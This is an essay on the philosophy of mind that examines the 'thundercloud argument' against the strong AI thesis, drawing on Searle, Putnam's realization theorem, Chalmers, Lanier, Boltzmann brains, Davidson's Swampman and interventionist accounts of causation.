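# Could a Thundercloud Think? Random Matter, Causal Interaction and the Strong AI Thesis

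## The thundercloud argument and the thesis it attacks

The thundercloud argument is an objection to the view that thinking consists in going through the right pattern of states, whatever the thing going through them is made of. A thundercloud contains a huge number of water droplets and ice crystals, which move, collide and gain or lose electric charge. Suppose that for a few minutes, by accident, their changes matched one for one the changes in a computer running a program for thought. If the view were right, the cloud would be thinking during that time. Most people find this absurd, and some philosophers conclude that the view is false. Others reply that the objection applies only to a careless statement of the view, because the cloud's states do not produce one another the way a thinker's beliefs, motives and plans do.

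The view has been known since 1980 as the strong AI thesis, a name it owes to the American philosopher John Searle.

### Searle's thesis

Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, distinguished two views of computer models of the mind. Weak AI treats the computer as a tool for framing and testing hypotheses about how people think, and Searle did not object to it. Strong AI is the claim that a suitably programmed computer literally has understanding and other mental states in virtue of its program. His example was a program by Roger Schank and colleagues at Yale that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burned to a crisp and storms out without paying. The machine could answer that the man did not eat the hamburger, although the story does not say so. According to Searle, enthusiasts held that such a machine really understood the story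 and that its program explained how people understand stories. The thundercloud argument bears only on the claim about real understanding.

The words "in virtue of its program" distinguish the strong AI thesis from the broader claim that machines can think. Searle accepted the broader claim. He took human beings to be machines that think, and in *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?* (1990) he left open whether someone might build a thinking machine out of silicon chips or vacuum tubes. But he denied that running the right program is enough. Someone can therefore be highly confident that machines could have minds without believing the strong AI thesis. In the expert survey *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), the median of 66 answers was a 90% probability that computer systems capable of subjective experience are possible in principle. A respondent could give that figure and still think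 that such a computer would owe its experience to something about its circuits.

The thesis also does not imply that all thought is computation. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artificial Intelligence* calls that view computationalism and distinguishes it from strong AI, on which some artificial computation is thought. A thinking cloud would be a problem for the idea that computation suffices for thought, but it would have no bearing on whether brains compute.

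### Programs, states and causal roles

A program is a list of instructions so explicit that someone can carry them out without knowing what they are for. Alan Turing wrote a chess program for what he called a paper machine, in which a person follows written instructions to do the computer's job by hand. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* points out that the operator need not know how to play chess, or even that the marks on the paper are chess moves. This is roughly what Searle means by calling programs formal, since the operator identifies the symbols by their shapes and doesn't use their meanings.

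A machine running a program is always in some state, and the program determines the next state from the present one and any input. A turnstile, for example, has two states, locked and unlocked. A coin unlocks it, and a push from someone walking through locks it again. A push while it is locked changes nothing, and neither does a second coin while it is unlocked. Those four rules are the whole program. A run is the sequence of states the machine actually goes through in some period, such as locked, unlocked, locked, unlocked as a few passengers use the turnstile. The run contains much less information than the rules. It doesn't show, for instance, whether a passenger who pushed without paying would have got through. A shutter banging in the wind can alternate in the same way between closed and open without being a turnstile.

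The strong AI thesis draws much of its appeal from functionalism, the view that a mental state is defined by its causal role, not its material. For a functionalist, pain is whatever state is typically caused by bodily damage and in turn causes distress, wincing and attempts to get away. The Stanford Encyclopedia compares this with being a door stop, which depends on what a thing does and not on what it is made of. Very different materials could therefore support the same mental state, which philosophers call multiple realizability. Hilary Putnam and Jerry Fodor argued for it, and *Testing the Machine Consciousness Hypothesis* (2025) retells their point with a Martian whose pain works by hydraulics. Computation then offered a convenient language for describing causal roles, and by the 1970s the computational picture of the mind was dominant.

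Searle treated functionalism and strong AI as sharing the idea that programs matter and hardware does not. This is a little hasty, because a causal role concerns what causes what, while a run, like the turnstile's, is only a record of the order in which things happened. The thundercloud argument depends on whether a functionalist who speaks of programs is committed to the causal role or only to the order of events.

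### The argument in steps

The argument is a *reductio ad absurdum*, which rejects a claim by deriving something absurd from it. Searle argued this way about thermostats. When the computer scientist John McCarthy wrote that even machines as simple as thermostats can have beliefs, Searle answered that the study of the mind starts from the fact that people have beliefs while thermostats, telephones and adding machines don't, and that a theory which implies otherwise is therefore false. The thundercloud argument replaces the thermostat with a cloud and goes as follows.

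1. If the strong AI thesis is true, whatever goes through a certain pattern of processes has thoughts.
2. A thundercloud could go through that pattern.
3. So, if the thesis is true, a thundercloud could have thoughts.
4. That is absurd.
5. So the thesis is false.

The steps follow from one another, provided that "could" keeps one sense throughout. Step 2 requires only that a cloud could match a program for thought, however unlikely that is and even if none ever has. This possibility can count against the thesis only if step 1 covers every possible case, including the freakish ones. On Searle's account it does, because he takes strong AI to hold that running the right program with the right inputs and outputs is constitutive of having thoughts about the world. Thinking would then occur wherever the program runs, whether in a laboratory or in a cloud. A defender could retreat to the weaker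 claim that, in our world, the systems that run such programs also happen to think. The possible cloud would not refute that claim, but the claim would no longer be an account of what thinking is.

Step 4 has two supports. The first is the conviction that clouds do not think. Searle would treat this as a fact from which any theory has to start, but such convictions can be doubted. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a thought experiment by David Cole in which each of his neurons is conscious and finds it implausible that the neurons' joint activity could amount to anyone's understanding English. The neurons would be wrong, and perhaps people are no better at judging unfamiliar systems. The second support is theoretical. Searle objected that if thermostats and livers have beliefs then "the mind is everywhere", and a science of the mind has failed to distinguish minds from the rest of nature.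 He added that the difference must lie in the systems themselves, or else any observer could choose to treat hurricanes as mental and people as not. This objection is better because it does not rest on a hunch about one strange case. But the accidental cloud cannot support it, since a theory that allowed a single thinking cloud in the history of the universe could still distinguish minds from other things. For the objection to work, ordinary clouds would have to match the program routinely, which requires a much looser notion of matching than a one-for-one accident.

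The thundercloud argument is easy to confuse with Searle's own argument, the Chinese room. Searle imagines himself locked in a room with English rules for answering one set of Chinese symbols with another. His answers are as good as a native speaker's, yet he understands no Chinese, so following the program cannot be what produces understanding. Searle later restated this as a set of premises, which Bishop gives in *Dancing with Pixies*: syntax is not sufficient for semantics, programs are formal, and minds have content. Searle concluded from these that programs are not minds. The cloud argument has no premise about syntax or meaning. Also, the man in the room writes down a symbol because he has read a rule that prescribes it, whereas the accidental cloud has no rule and nobody to follow one. A reader can therefore dismiss the cloud as a counterexample and still worry about the Chinese room.

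### Where the cloud comes from

Thought experiments with outlandish computers are older than Searle's paper, and the Stanford Encyclopedia collects several. In a 1961 story by Anatoly Mickevich, 1,400 mathematics students in a stadium pass binary numbers to one another for four hours and learn the next day that together they translated a sentence from Portuguese. In 1974 Lawrence Davis described a giant robot whose pain consists of telephone lines and the work of office staff. In 1978 Ned Block imagined the whole population of China telephoning one another in the pattern in which neurons fire. Searle added a brain made of water pipes and borrowed from Joseph Weizenbaum a computer made of a roll of toilet paper and a pile of small stones.

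These thought experiments are all meant to make functionalism look silly, but they represent it more fairly than the thundercloud does. In Block's case, a citizen picks up the phone because another citizen dialled, so the parts act on one another much as neurons do. Block preserved the causal roles, which is why a functionalist may find it hard to deny that the population of China is in pain. The accidental cloud preserves only the order of events, which makes it both a more ridiculous candidate for a mind and an easier one for functionalists to reject.

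Searle brings weather into the discussion. He mentions hurricanes as things an observer might choose to call mental, lists a set of wind machines among the possible ways to run a program, and remarks that nobody expects a computer simulation of a rainstorm to leave people drenched. None of these examples is a cloud that thinks by accident. A much closer example appears in *Strong vs. Weak AI* (Gams, 1995), which summarises how the philosopher Aaron Sloman graded versions of the thesis from strong to weak. In this example, someone throws sheets of paper into the air and a new and interesting story emerges by chance. Gams remarks that nothing intelligent has come into being, because the mechanism that executes a program must have a stronger causal relation to it than that. Whoever first replaced the paper with a thundercloud, both the objection and the standard reply to it were in print by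 1995.

### The pattern version and the production version

The reply rests on Sloman's distinction between two versions of the strong AI thesis. On the pattern version, it is enough for mental states that the right pattern of processes occurs. On the production version, the processes must also come about in the right sort of way. Sloman argued that Searle attacked the pattern version while most of his opponents were defending the production version.

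Sloman called the pattern version "strong strong AI" and the production version "weak strong AI", but others have used these terms differently. Gams uses "strong strong AI" for the claim that even thermostats have feelings, and *Weak Strong AI*, an elaboration of a reply to the Chinese room, takes its title from the claim that computers can achieve some cases of understanding.

A case with neurons shows the difference between the pattern and production versions more clearly than a cloud can. *Minds and Material Composition* describes a "de-integrated brain", in which every neuron is cut off from its former neighbours and connected by a filament to a central controller. The controller has instructions to fire the neurons exactly as they would have fired had they stayed connected to each other. The pattern of firing is unchanged, but no neuron now fires because another one did. On the pattern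 version, the experience that went with the original firing must still be there. On the production version, whether it is still there is an open question. The controller may be doing what the connections used to do, so one would have to examine it to find out, whereas the accidental cloud has no controller to examine.

The first step of the thundercloud argument is that, if the thesis is true, whatever goes through a certain pattern of processes has thoughts. This is correct for the pattern version of the thesis, since it little more than restates that version. It is false for the production version, which guarantees thoughts only to things in which the pattern comes about in the right way. One could try to repair the argument by adding this condition to the first step, but the second step would then need it too. That step would become the claim that a thundercloud could go through the pattern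 *with each stage produced in the right way*. The accident gives no reason to believe this, because what made it an accident was that the droplets were not producing the pattern in that way. If some extraordinary cloud did meet the condition, with its charges and currents making one another follow the program as the parts of a computer do, it would be a computer, and calling its thoughts absurd would beg the question against functionalism.

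Both Searle and defenders of machine minds have sometimes used wording that fits the pattern version, but Sloman's complaint about Searle is only partly fair. Searle wrote that formal properties have no causal powers by themselves "except the power, when instantiated, to produce the next stage of the formalism". This exception is a weak production requirement, and the man in the Chinese room satisfies it. Elsewhere Searle wrote more loosely that everything is a digital computer, which is hard to believe unless running a program takes only having states in a suitable order. A reviewer of the physicist Roger Penrose in The New York Review of Books found it plausible that any "computer" formally similar to a brain will be conscious. The reviewer rightly called formal similarity the crucial idea, because if it means similarity in the order of states, the thundercloud qualifies. Hauser (1997),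 in *Searle's Chinese Box*, describes the doctrine that identifies minds with programs more carefully, as the claim that anything that "(rightly)" computes must be thinking. The production version specifies what "rightly" requires.

In *The emperor's real mind*, a long review of Penrose, Sloman (1992) distinguished eight forms of the thesis. He judged the excessively strong ones, including the pattern version, not worth defending or attacking, and thought the weaker ones still problematic. His guiding premise was that intelligence depends on how something does things rather than what it does.

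### Three ways to answer

A defender of the strong AI thesis can deny the first step, deny the second, or accept that a thundercloud could have thoughts.

The second step is harder to deny than it looks. The argument needs only a possible match, so it doesn't matter how improbable the match is. A critic has to claim that nothing that happens in a cloud, however lucky, would count as going through the states of a program. Whether that is true depends on what it takes for a physical thing to be in such a state, and in particular on who chooses the mapping, the rule that assigns each condition of the droplets to a state of the program. Putnam and Searle both constructed cases in which very unlikely objects count as running programs under a permissive mapping.

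Accepting the conclusion is at least consistent. McCarthy took a step in this direction by ascribing beliefs to thermostats, and a philosopher who distrusts intuitions about strange systems may follow him. How serious the problem is depends on how many clouds think. One thinking cloud in the history of the universe would be a curiosity, but if every cloud thinks every possible thought, the thesis no longer distinguishes minds from anything else.

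A functionalist who denies the first step adopts the production version, which should come naturally to her, because functionalism has always been about causal roles. But she then has to say what the right sort of way is without mentioning neurons or any other particular material. If her condition is too weak, some cloud will meet it by luck. If it is so strict that only brains and things with the special powers of brains can meet it, she has arrived at Searle's own position, that a program is never enough.

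## Two ways a cloud might match a program

Step 2 of the thundercloud argument is the claim that a thundercloud could go through the pattern of a program for thought. This could mean that somebody writes out a run of the program and fixes the mapping from droplets to program states beforehand, and the droplets then happen to follow the run. Or it could mean that somebody watches a cloud and afterwards devises a mapping under which whatever it did counts as running the program. A lucky match with a mapping fixed beforehand would be rarer than anything ever observed, but a mapping can be devised afterwards for every cloud. Philosophers who hold that rocks, walls and storms run programs have mostly relied on mappings devised afterwards.

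### Putnam's theorem

The most detailed of these arguments comes from Putnam, who had been one of functionalism's founders. In an appendix to his 1988 book *Representation and Reality*, he offered a proof that "every ordinary open system is a realization of every abstract finite automaton" (quoted in Giunti 2017, *What is a physical realization*). A finite automaton, or finite-state automaton, is an abstract machine with a finite list of states and a rule that determines which state follows which, like the turnstile. An open system is one that its surroundings can affect, which includes clouds, rocks and nearly everything else. "Realization" is Putnam's word for implementation. Giunti remarks that neither philosophers nor AI researchers have agreed on what it means, which may be why such a theorem is possible.

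If Putnam is right and running a certain automaton is enough for having a mind, then every rock has a mind. Putnam took this to show that computation cannot be the foundation of a theory of the mind.

Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, explains Putnam's proof using a rock, but a cloud works just as well. The proof starts from the cloud's total state at an instant, which includes the exact position, speed and charge of every droplet. Putnam assumes that an ordinary system is never in the same total state twice, because light and gravity from some natural clock are always reaching it and changing it slightly. Chalmers points out that several such signals might cancel out, but he accepts the assumption because the theorem would be striking even if it applied only to systems that never repeat a state. An exact repetition is unlikely in a thundercloud, where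 winds are throwing the droplets about.

Let s1 be the collection of all the total states that the cloud passes through in the first of the seven minutes from 12:00 to 12:07. The total states of the second minute make up s2, and so on up to s7. Because the cloud never repeats a total state, no total state belongs to two collections, and at every moment of the seven minutes the cloud is in exactly one of s1 to s7.

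Putnam's example is an automaton that alternates between two states, A and B, so over seven steps it has to go through ABABABA. We can find this run in the cloud if we define a physical state *a* as being in s1, s3, s5 or s7, and *b* as being in s2, s4 or s6, and then let *a* stand for A and *b* for B. The table shows this mapping and a second one that turns the same seven minutes into a run of an automaton that cycles through three states.

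| Minute starting at | Collection the cloud is in | Two-state automaton | Three-state automaton |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12:00 | s1 | A | A |
| 12:01 | s2 | B | B |
| 12:02 | s3 | A | C |
| 12:03 | s4 | B | A |
| 12:04 | s5 | A | B |
| 12:05 | s6 | B | C |
| 12:06 | s7 | A | A |

The same construction works for much larger numbers. If a program for thought goes through a trillion states in seven minutes, we divide the seven minutes into a trillion intervals and match them with the states in order. Whenever the program returns to a state, we add the new interval to the group that already stands for that state.

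Putnam argued that the cloud's being in *a* causes it to pass into *b*, not just that the states come in the right order. Suppose a being with unlimited mathematical ability knew that the cloud was in *a* at a certain moment and knew what was acting on its boundary then. It could work out the cloud's total state. From that state, the laws of nature and all later outside influences on the cloud, it could work out that the cloud would next be in *b*. Chalmers replies that Putnam is not entitled to rely on the later influences, and that an implementation must also determine what would have happened under other conditions.

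Many people first object that *a* and *b* are not real states of a cloud. "Lit" and "dark" describe a lamp, but nobody would pick out the state of being as the cloud was in the first, third, fifth or seventh minute. Chalmers does not press this objection, because it requires an objective line between natural and unnatural states, which nobody has managed to draw, and whether something has a mind should not depend on a line that people draw to suit themselves. He also rejects the objection that Putnam's states depend on the time. Putnam uses the time only to pick out certain total states. If the cloud somehow returned at midnight to one of its total states from 12:02, it would be in *a* again.

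Putnam claimed his theorem in this general form only for automata that have no inputs or outputs. He recognised that inputs and outputs cannot be interpreted as freely as internal states, because a thing either answers a question or it doesn't. For automata with inputs and outputs, he made the weaker claim that anything with the right behaviour implements them, whatever happens inside it. Functionalism would then collapse into behaviourism, the view that having a mind consists in being disposed to behave in certain ways. That would be a problem for functionalists, but the weaker claim doesn't apply to the cloud, which cannot answer questions about hamburgers. And since Searle's statement of the strong AI thesis mentions the right inputs and outputs, a defender can object that Putnam's cloud is not running the program in the required sense. The objection is correct but limited, because a person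 who lies awake in a dark and silent room, saying nothing, is still thinking, and it would be odd if only her inputs and outputs distinguished her from a cloud.

### A mapping written afterwards

The problem with Putnam's cloud is clearer if we consider what happens at 12:07. The automaton has just been in A, so its rule requires it to go into B. The cloud enters a total state that, by Putnam's own assumption, it has never been in before, so that state belongs to neither *a* nor *b*. We therefore can't check whether the cloud is still following the rule, and can only wait until 12:08 and add whatever total states occurred to *b*.

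The warning lamp at a railway crossing also alternates between two states, but anyone can say beforehand what "lit" and "dark" mean. If the lamp is lit now, it should be dark in a second, and if it is still lit then, it is faulty. Putnam's cloud cannot fail in this way. If a gust had scattered half the droplets at 12:03, a slightly different mapping would still have produced ABABABA. Any cloud in any weather can be mapped to any of the 128 possible sequences of seven As and Bs, so we learn nothing about this cloud from being told that it went through ABABABA.

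Searle reached a similar result with a much simpler argument in *The Rediscovery of the Mind*. He claimed that the wall behind him was running WordStar, a word processor of the time, because some pattern in the movements of its molecules has the same form as the program. If the wall is big enough, it is running every program, including any program that the brain runs. Searle gave no method for finding the pattern. Putnam's method would work, but it requires complete records of both a WordStar session and the molecules' movements. Nobody could therefore use the wall to write a letter, because they would need to know each sentence already to find it in those movements.

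Immediately after presenting the wall, Searle wrote that universal realizability, the result that everything runs every program, was not a serious problem. Readers who cite the wall as a refutation of the strong AI thesis tend to miss this. He noted that programmers and engineers treat the result as a quirk of the textbook definitions, and that it would disappear under a stricter definition that mentioned the causal relations among a program's states and whether anyone can program and control the mechanism. With these additions, Searle wrote, "the pattern is not enough". By his own account, then, the wall counts only against definitions that require only a pattern. He had a further reason for denying that brains are computers. He argued that a process counts as computation only relative to an observer, and he held that no stricter definition would remove this objection.

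### Lanier's storm

The version closest to the thundercloud comes from the computer scientist Jaron Lanier. His *Mindless Thought Experiments* starts with the familiar story in which software replaces a person's neurons one by one, until the whole mind is a program and therefore a long list of numbers. A sensor then reads the position of every raindrop in a storm, which gives another long list of numbers. Lanier imagines searching all possible computers up to some enormous size for one that would run the raindrop numbers as a program equivalent to that person's brain. The list of computers is finite, and he assumes the search would succeed. He asks whether the rainstorm is then conscious, and whether it is conscious as that person.

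He anticipates objections and changes the story to answer them. If someone objects that the raindrops are only a passive program, with nothing to run it, he measures a larger storm and looks for a computer that reads the drops as both the brain and the machine running it. If someone objects that this machine is never switched on, he gets a better sensor that follows the drops over several minutes, and looks for a computer that reads their movements as the brain's activity over time. The thundercloud argument is complete only at this stage, because it needs a running program and a list of positions is at most a program. He writes that such a storm might implement millions of minds in a few minutes.

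Then someone objects that raindrops do not influence one another. Lanier answers by replacing the rain with a swarm of asteroids, which all attract one another by gravity. His *You Can't Argue with a Zombie* uses a meteor shower instead, and his *Jaron's World* uses hailstones and dates the idea to the mid-1990s. Hailstones and raindrops are interchangeable here, but the asteroids add to the argument because Lanier uses them to answer the objection that the production version depends on.

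The answer fails because gravity is the wrong kind of influence. Asteroids pull on one another according to their masses and distances, whatever program anyone reads into them. Lanier's hailstone story illustrates this with a customer who carries one set of hailstorm data around a shop that stocks every possible design of computer. The data run as a word processor on some machines, as a video game or tax software on others, and as the customer's brain on one. The hailstones did the same thing in every case, so whatever makes the data into tax software on one machine and a mind on another must come from the machine.

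Lanier partly sees the difficulty. In a note to the zombie essay, he admits that it would be trivial to build a computer with a large lookup table that converts the meteor data into the brain. This feels like cheating to him, so he asks for a computer with no built-in advance knowledge of the brain and proposes to search for one, much as one might crack a very large code.

The comparison with codes weakens his argument. Suppose that four droplets give the digits 0110 and four neurons give 1011. The key "flip, flip, keep, flip" turns the first string into the second. Such a key exists for every cloud and every brain, but one can write it down only after seeing both strings, and it is as long as the string it produces. A cleverly designed computer might contain less information than such a key, but only up to a point. Zenil (2013), in *A Behavioural Foundation for Natural Computing and a Programmability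 Test*, explains the relevant measure, algorithmic complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that outputs a given string. If the raindrops have nothing to do with the brain, knowing where they were does not make it any easier to specify what the brain did. So a computer that turns the raindrops' positions into the brain's activity must contain roughly as much information as it would take to specify that activity without them. It might contain a program for the brain, in which case the computer would be doing whatever thinking went on, or it might contain a disguised record of the brain's run. Searching for the computer instead of designing it makes no difference, because the searcher has to know what the brain did in order to reject every machine that doesn't reproduce it.

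Lanier mentions a related complaint, that his computers have to know in advance what they are going to do, while real ones do not. He finds this remarkable because it seems to attribute a mystical free will to ordinary deterministic computers, but the complaint doesn't require that. A deterministic computer can move from one state to the next without anyone knowing beforehand what the next state will be, whereas the customer in the shop can't choose her machine until the storm is over.

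Zenil proposes a test that would detect the difference. The tester gives a system many different inputs, records what it does each time, compresses the records with ordinary compression software, and measures how much the compressed lengths vary as the runs get longer. A rock scores zero because it looks the same whatever anyone does to it. A lamp, which has two positions, scores close to zero, while brains and general-purpose computers score highest. A cloud is a harder case than a rock because a small disturbance can change it a great deal. But Zenil takes programmability to combine variability with control from outside, and only the variability is obvious in a cloud. He doesn't rule out systems like hurricanes in advance, which seems right. If someone learned to make storms do arithmetic by seeding them with ice in the right places, those storms would be computing, and nobody would need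 to construct a mapping afterward.

Lanier did not claim to know where consciousness is and isn't. He thought the most telling result was that defenders of machine minds disagreed about the stage at which his story goes wrong. Some of them proposed that only the smallest physical system with the right form is conscious. He pointed out that this would probably exclude the brain, which is unlikely to be the smallest system with the form of its own thoughts. He is right, so a defender of the strong AI thesis should look for a condition on how the states come about rather than on size.

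### Matching by chance

An accidental match is more serious because it involves no cheating. Suppose a program has ten parts, each of which is on or off at every step. Before the storm, somebody assigns one droplet to each part, decides that a positive charge means on and a negative charge means off, and writes down a run of the program. If the droplets then follow that run, they really have matched it, because nobody could have adjusted the mapping to fit what the cloud did.

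The probability of this is easy to calculate if we treat each droplet's charge as a fair coin toss, repeated at every step and independent of all the other tosses. Real droplets don't behave this way, but the assumption simplifies the arithmetic. Each droplet has a one in two chance of carrying the right charge at a given step, so the probability that *n* droplets are all correct is 2⁻ⁿ. For *T* steps in a row it is 2⁻ⁿᵀ. With ten droplets and ten steps, the probability is 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 8 × 10⁻³¹. If each step lasts one second and an observer starts again every ten seconds, she can expect to wait roughly thirty trillion times the age of the universe.

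A program for thought would have far more than ten parts. Lanier puts the number of neurons in a human brain at between 100 and 200 billion. If we take the lower figure and count each neuron as either firing or not firing, the probability of matching a brain for a single step has about thirty billion zeros after the decimal point before the first nonzero digit.

None of this refutes step 2, because 2⁻ⁿᵀ is never zero. But matching the run so far gives the cloud no tendency to keep matching it. If ten droplets have followed the run for ten steps by chance, the probability that they also get the eleventh step right is 2⁻¹⁰, or about 0.001. After ten million correct steps, the probability that they get the next one right is still about 0.001, just as earlier heads do not change the next toss of a fair coin.

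In a working mechanism, by contrast, the current state causes the next one. Because the turnstile is unlocked, a push will turn it and lock it again. Suppose someone wires ten switches so that each setting causes the next one the program prescribes, with one failure in a million steps. The probability that the switches get the next step right is then 0.999999. It would be the same if she had first moved them by hand to another setting, because they would go on to whatever the program prescribes after that one. The ten droplets have one chance in 1,024 of doing what the program prescribes, because their present state makes no difference to what they are likely to do next.

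A critic might object that nothing in a thundercloud really happens by chance. Droplets obey the laws of physics, collisions and air currents link their movements, and the cloud's condition at one moment helps to produce its condition at the next. All of this is true, so the tossed coins are only a model, and the reply to the thundercloud argument should not claim that nothing in the cloud causes anything else. A droplet becomes positive because it has collided with an ice crystal, and perhaps the crystal was there because of an updraught a moment earlier. But what the droplet stands for has no effect on these causes, and it is an accident that their results agree with the program. If the droplets are linked, the probability of agreement at the next step may be higher or lower than 0.001, but that is because of how clouds work, and the program in the envelope plays no part in it.

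A real cloud also contains many more than ten droplets, which makes it easy to confuse a lucky match with a mapping devised afterwards. Suppose that a million droplets all behave like tossed coins for ten steps. Each droplet can have any of 1,024 histories, so on average close to a thousand droplets will have followed any particular one. An observer who waits until the end can therefore look for a droplet that did what each part of the program was supposed to do. She will almost certainly find ten that match the whole run, whereas ten droplets picked beforehand would have matched it with a probability of only 8 × 10⁻³¹. At the eleventh step, the probability that her ten droplets are all right is about 0.001, the same as for any other ten. A larger cloud barely helps her, since doubling the number of droplets lets her match only about one more step.

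Critics of the strong AI thesis cannot combine the advantages of both kinds of match. If they fix the mapping beforehand, they get at most a rare accidental match. To get thinking clouds everywhere, as Searle's complaint about thermostats and livers requires, they have to choose the droplets or the mapping afterwards. "Going through the pattern" then requires so little that few people who believed in the strong AI thesis can have meant that. The pattern version, if it really requires nothing except the pattern, faces a problem with either kind of match. Its defender may be able to rule out mappings devised afterwards, but she still has to grant thoughts to a cloud that matched the program by luck at every step.

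### Accidental brains

The fact that the cloud is an accident does not show that it doesn't think. In two well-known thought experiments, a thinker, or what looks like one, comes into being by accident and then works properly.

The nineteenth-century Austrian physicist Ludwig Boltzmann explained heat by the random motion of molecules. On his account, matter left to itself will very occasionally fall into an ordered arrangement by chance, and smaller arrangements form more often than larger ones. Given enough time, a complete human brain could form this way from drifting particles. Cosmologists call this a Boltzmann brain, and they worry about it because a universe that lasted long enough might contain more of these brains than ordinary ones.

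A Boltzmann brain is as improbable as a thinking thundercloud sounds, but the luck comes when its particles assemble into real neurons with real connections. If the brain then holds together for a second or two, one neuron fires because others have fired, as in anybody's head. Keeping the firing in the right order takes no further luck, although keeping the brain from freezing or falling apart may take a good deal. A Boltzmann brain that lasted only a billionth of a second would have the structure of a brain but none of the activity, because no neuron would have had time to affect its neighbours. But the production version gives no reason to deny thoughts to one that lasts longer.

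For ten droplets to follow a program by luck, ten coin tosses have to come out right at every step. Suppose instead that chance has to produce only the first state, which takes ten tosses, and a mechanism that causes all the later ones, which takes another thousand. The total is then 1,010 tosses however long the run lasts, provided the mechanism does not break down. The two routes are equally improbable at 101 steps, and the accidental mechanism is more probable for any longer run. Someone who learned only that a cloud had followed a program for thought for an hour should therefore think it more likely that a computer had formed inside it by accident than that its droplets had been lucky the whole time. The thundercloud argument stipulates that there is no such computer, but this is easy to forget. People who are inclined to credit the cloud with thoughts after a long match may be responding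 to evidence of a mechanism that the argument rules out.

The American philosopher Donald Davidson published the other thought experiment in 1987. Lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp while Davidson is standing nearby. His body is destroyed, and by pure coincidence the tree turns into an exact physical copy of him. The copy, which he calls Swampman, walks out of the swamp and seems to recognise Davidson's friends. It greets them in what sounds like English, moves into Davidson's house and appears to write philosophy, and nobody notices the difference.

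Davidson nevertheless denied that Swampman has thoughts, because it lacks a history. It has never met Davidson's friends, so it cannot recognise them. It never learned the word "house" from dealings with houses, so it means nothing when it makes that sound. Davidson held that what a person's words and thoughts are about depends on how she acquired them, and Swampman acquired its apparent thoughts through a flash of lightning.

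Someone who agrees with Davidson will also deny that the thundercloud thinks, since it never learned a word either. But this objection is separate from the one about causal interaction. Swampman's states cause one another just as Davidson's did. If it seems to remember leaving a book in the kitchen and seems to want the book, these states together make it go to the kitchen. A functionalist who thinks that causal roles are enough may therefore accept that Swampman thinks, while still denying that the cloud does. She might also agree with Davidson in part, and hold that Swampman's early thoughts are not about Davidson's friends but that its headache is real.

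The two deficiencies also differ in that only Swampman's can be remedied over time. After a month in Davidson's house, Swampman will have met Davidson's friends and handled his books, and by Davidson's own reasoning it should presumably begin to have thoughts about them. This is possible because what happens to Swampman leaves traces that affect what it does later. However long the thundercloud happens to match the program, nothing that happens at one step is stored so as to guide the next in the way the program prescribes, so any appearance of learning is another coincidence.

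The opposite of Swampman can test which deficiency matters. Suppose that a woman has an ordinary past, with parents, teachers and friends, and that at noon every connection between her neurons fails. Her brain is then like the de-integrated brain, except that her neurons keep firing as before by luck rather than because of a controller. Davidson's reason for denying thoughts to Swampman does not apply to her, because she has a past. Her brain consists of the usual material, but since noon no neuron has caused another to fire. Anyone who doubts that she is thinking at one minute past twelve has the same reason to doubt that the thundercloud is thinking, and that reason has nothing to do with water, weather or how the cloud began.

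## What it takes for states to interact causally

The droplets in a thundercloud affect one another through collisions and air currents. So when defenders of the production version say that the cloud's states do not interact as thoughts do, they must be making the narrower claim that the states somebody has labelled as parts of a program do not cause one another in the way the program specifies.

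A cloud may even run a very small program. Charge builds up, lightning discharges it, and charge builds up again, which is roughly a two-state automaton. Chalmers accepts that most physical systems implement some automaton this simple. He doesn't consider this a problem, because a program for thought would be vastly more complicated, and very few systems would implement it.

### Changing one part at a time

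Suppose a program has three parts, x, y and z, each of which is always either 0 or 1. Its rule is that z becomes 1 if x and y were both 1 at the previous step, and 0 otherwise. Two switches in series with a lamp run this program, because current reaches the lamp only when both switches are closed. Now suppose that before the storm we assign x, y and z to three droplets, with a positive charge standing for 1 and a negative charge for 0. At noon the droplets for x and y are both positive, and a second later the droplet for z is positive, as the rule requires.

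| x now | y now | z next, by the rule | Did the droplets show this? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | No |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | No |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | Yes |

The droplets have matched only one of the table's four rows. There are 2⁴ = 16 possible rules for getting z from x and y, and eight of them put a 1 in the bottom row. They include "z is next 1 if x or y is 1", "z copies x" and "z is always 1". What happened at noon fits all eight. The droplets implement our rule only if z would have been negative had x, y or both been negative. These three conditions are counterfactuals, statements of what would have happened if some state had been different.

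In ordinary speech, a counterfactual can be true without identifying a cause. We might say that if the barometer had been falling this morning, there would have been a storm this afternoon. In a sense this is true, because a falling barometer would have meant low pressure. To rule out such cases, many philosophers and statisticians explain causal claims in terms of interventions, which change one part of a system from outside, with the rest held fixed, to see what else changes. If we push the barometer's needle down, no storm follows, so the needle does not cause storms.

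If we open switch x while y is closed, the lamp goes dark, as the table requires. Now suppose an experimenter could reverse the charge on droplet x in the cloud just before noon. The rule then requires z to be negative a second later. But z gets its positive charge from an ice crystal that hits it half a second after noon, and the crystal still arrives, so z is positive and the rule fails.

That is slightly too simple, because a reversed charge alters the forces on everything nearby, and small differences can grow in a storm. If x's charge were reversed, the crystal might miss z and leave it negative. Then x would have made the difference to z that the rule requires, but in slightly different air the same reversal would have left z positive. Some influence between the droplets is therefore not enough, because it has to follow the table whatever the wind is doing.

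Testing one intervention is not enough either. While y is open, changing x does not affect the lamp, so a careless experimenter would conclude that x has no connection with it. Under the rule "z is next 1 if x or y is 1", if both start at 1, we can change either one alone without affecting z, although both matter. The test has to cover every combination because the effect of one part depends on the state of the other, which is also why "interaction" is a good word for it.

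With *n* two-valued parts, the table has 2ⁿ rows. Ten parts give 1,024 rows, and a run of ten successive states shows at most nine of them, one for each change of state. Forty parts give more than a trillion. For the neurons in a brain, the number of rows has about thirty billion digits, and nobody lives long enough to go through more than a tiny fraction of them. This doesn't count against brains, because a mechanism need not store its rows one by one. Connecting the two switches in series fixes all four rows, and a large system can likewise determine an enormous table if each part responds to a few others. Rows that never come up certainly matter to which program a system is running, but whether they could matter to what somebody is *thinking* is a further dispute.

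A critic might extend the luck to the experiments, so that whenever the experimenter changes x or y, z happens to do the right thing. This is possible, however improbable, but a test result is only evidence for a counterfactual. A fair coin that lands heads forty times in a row may wrongly persuade everyone that it has two heads. Similarly, luck could produce any series of results without making it true that z *would* follow x and y if the winds were different. Luck could also produce a mechanism that made this true, as it does in a Boltzmann brain, but then the droplets really would be running the program.

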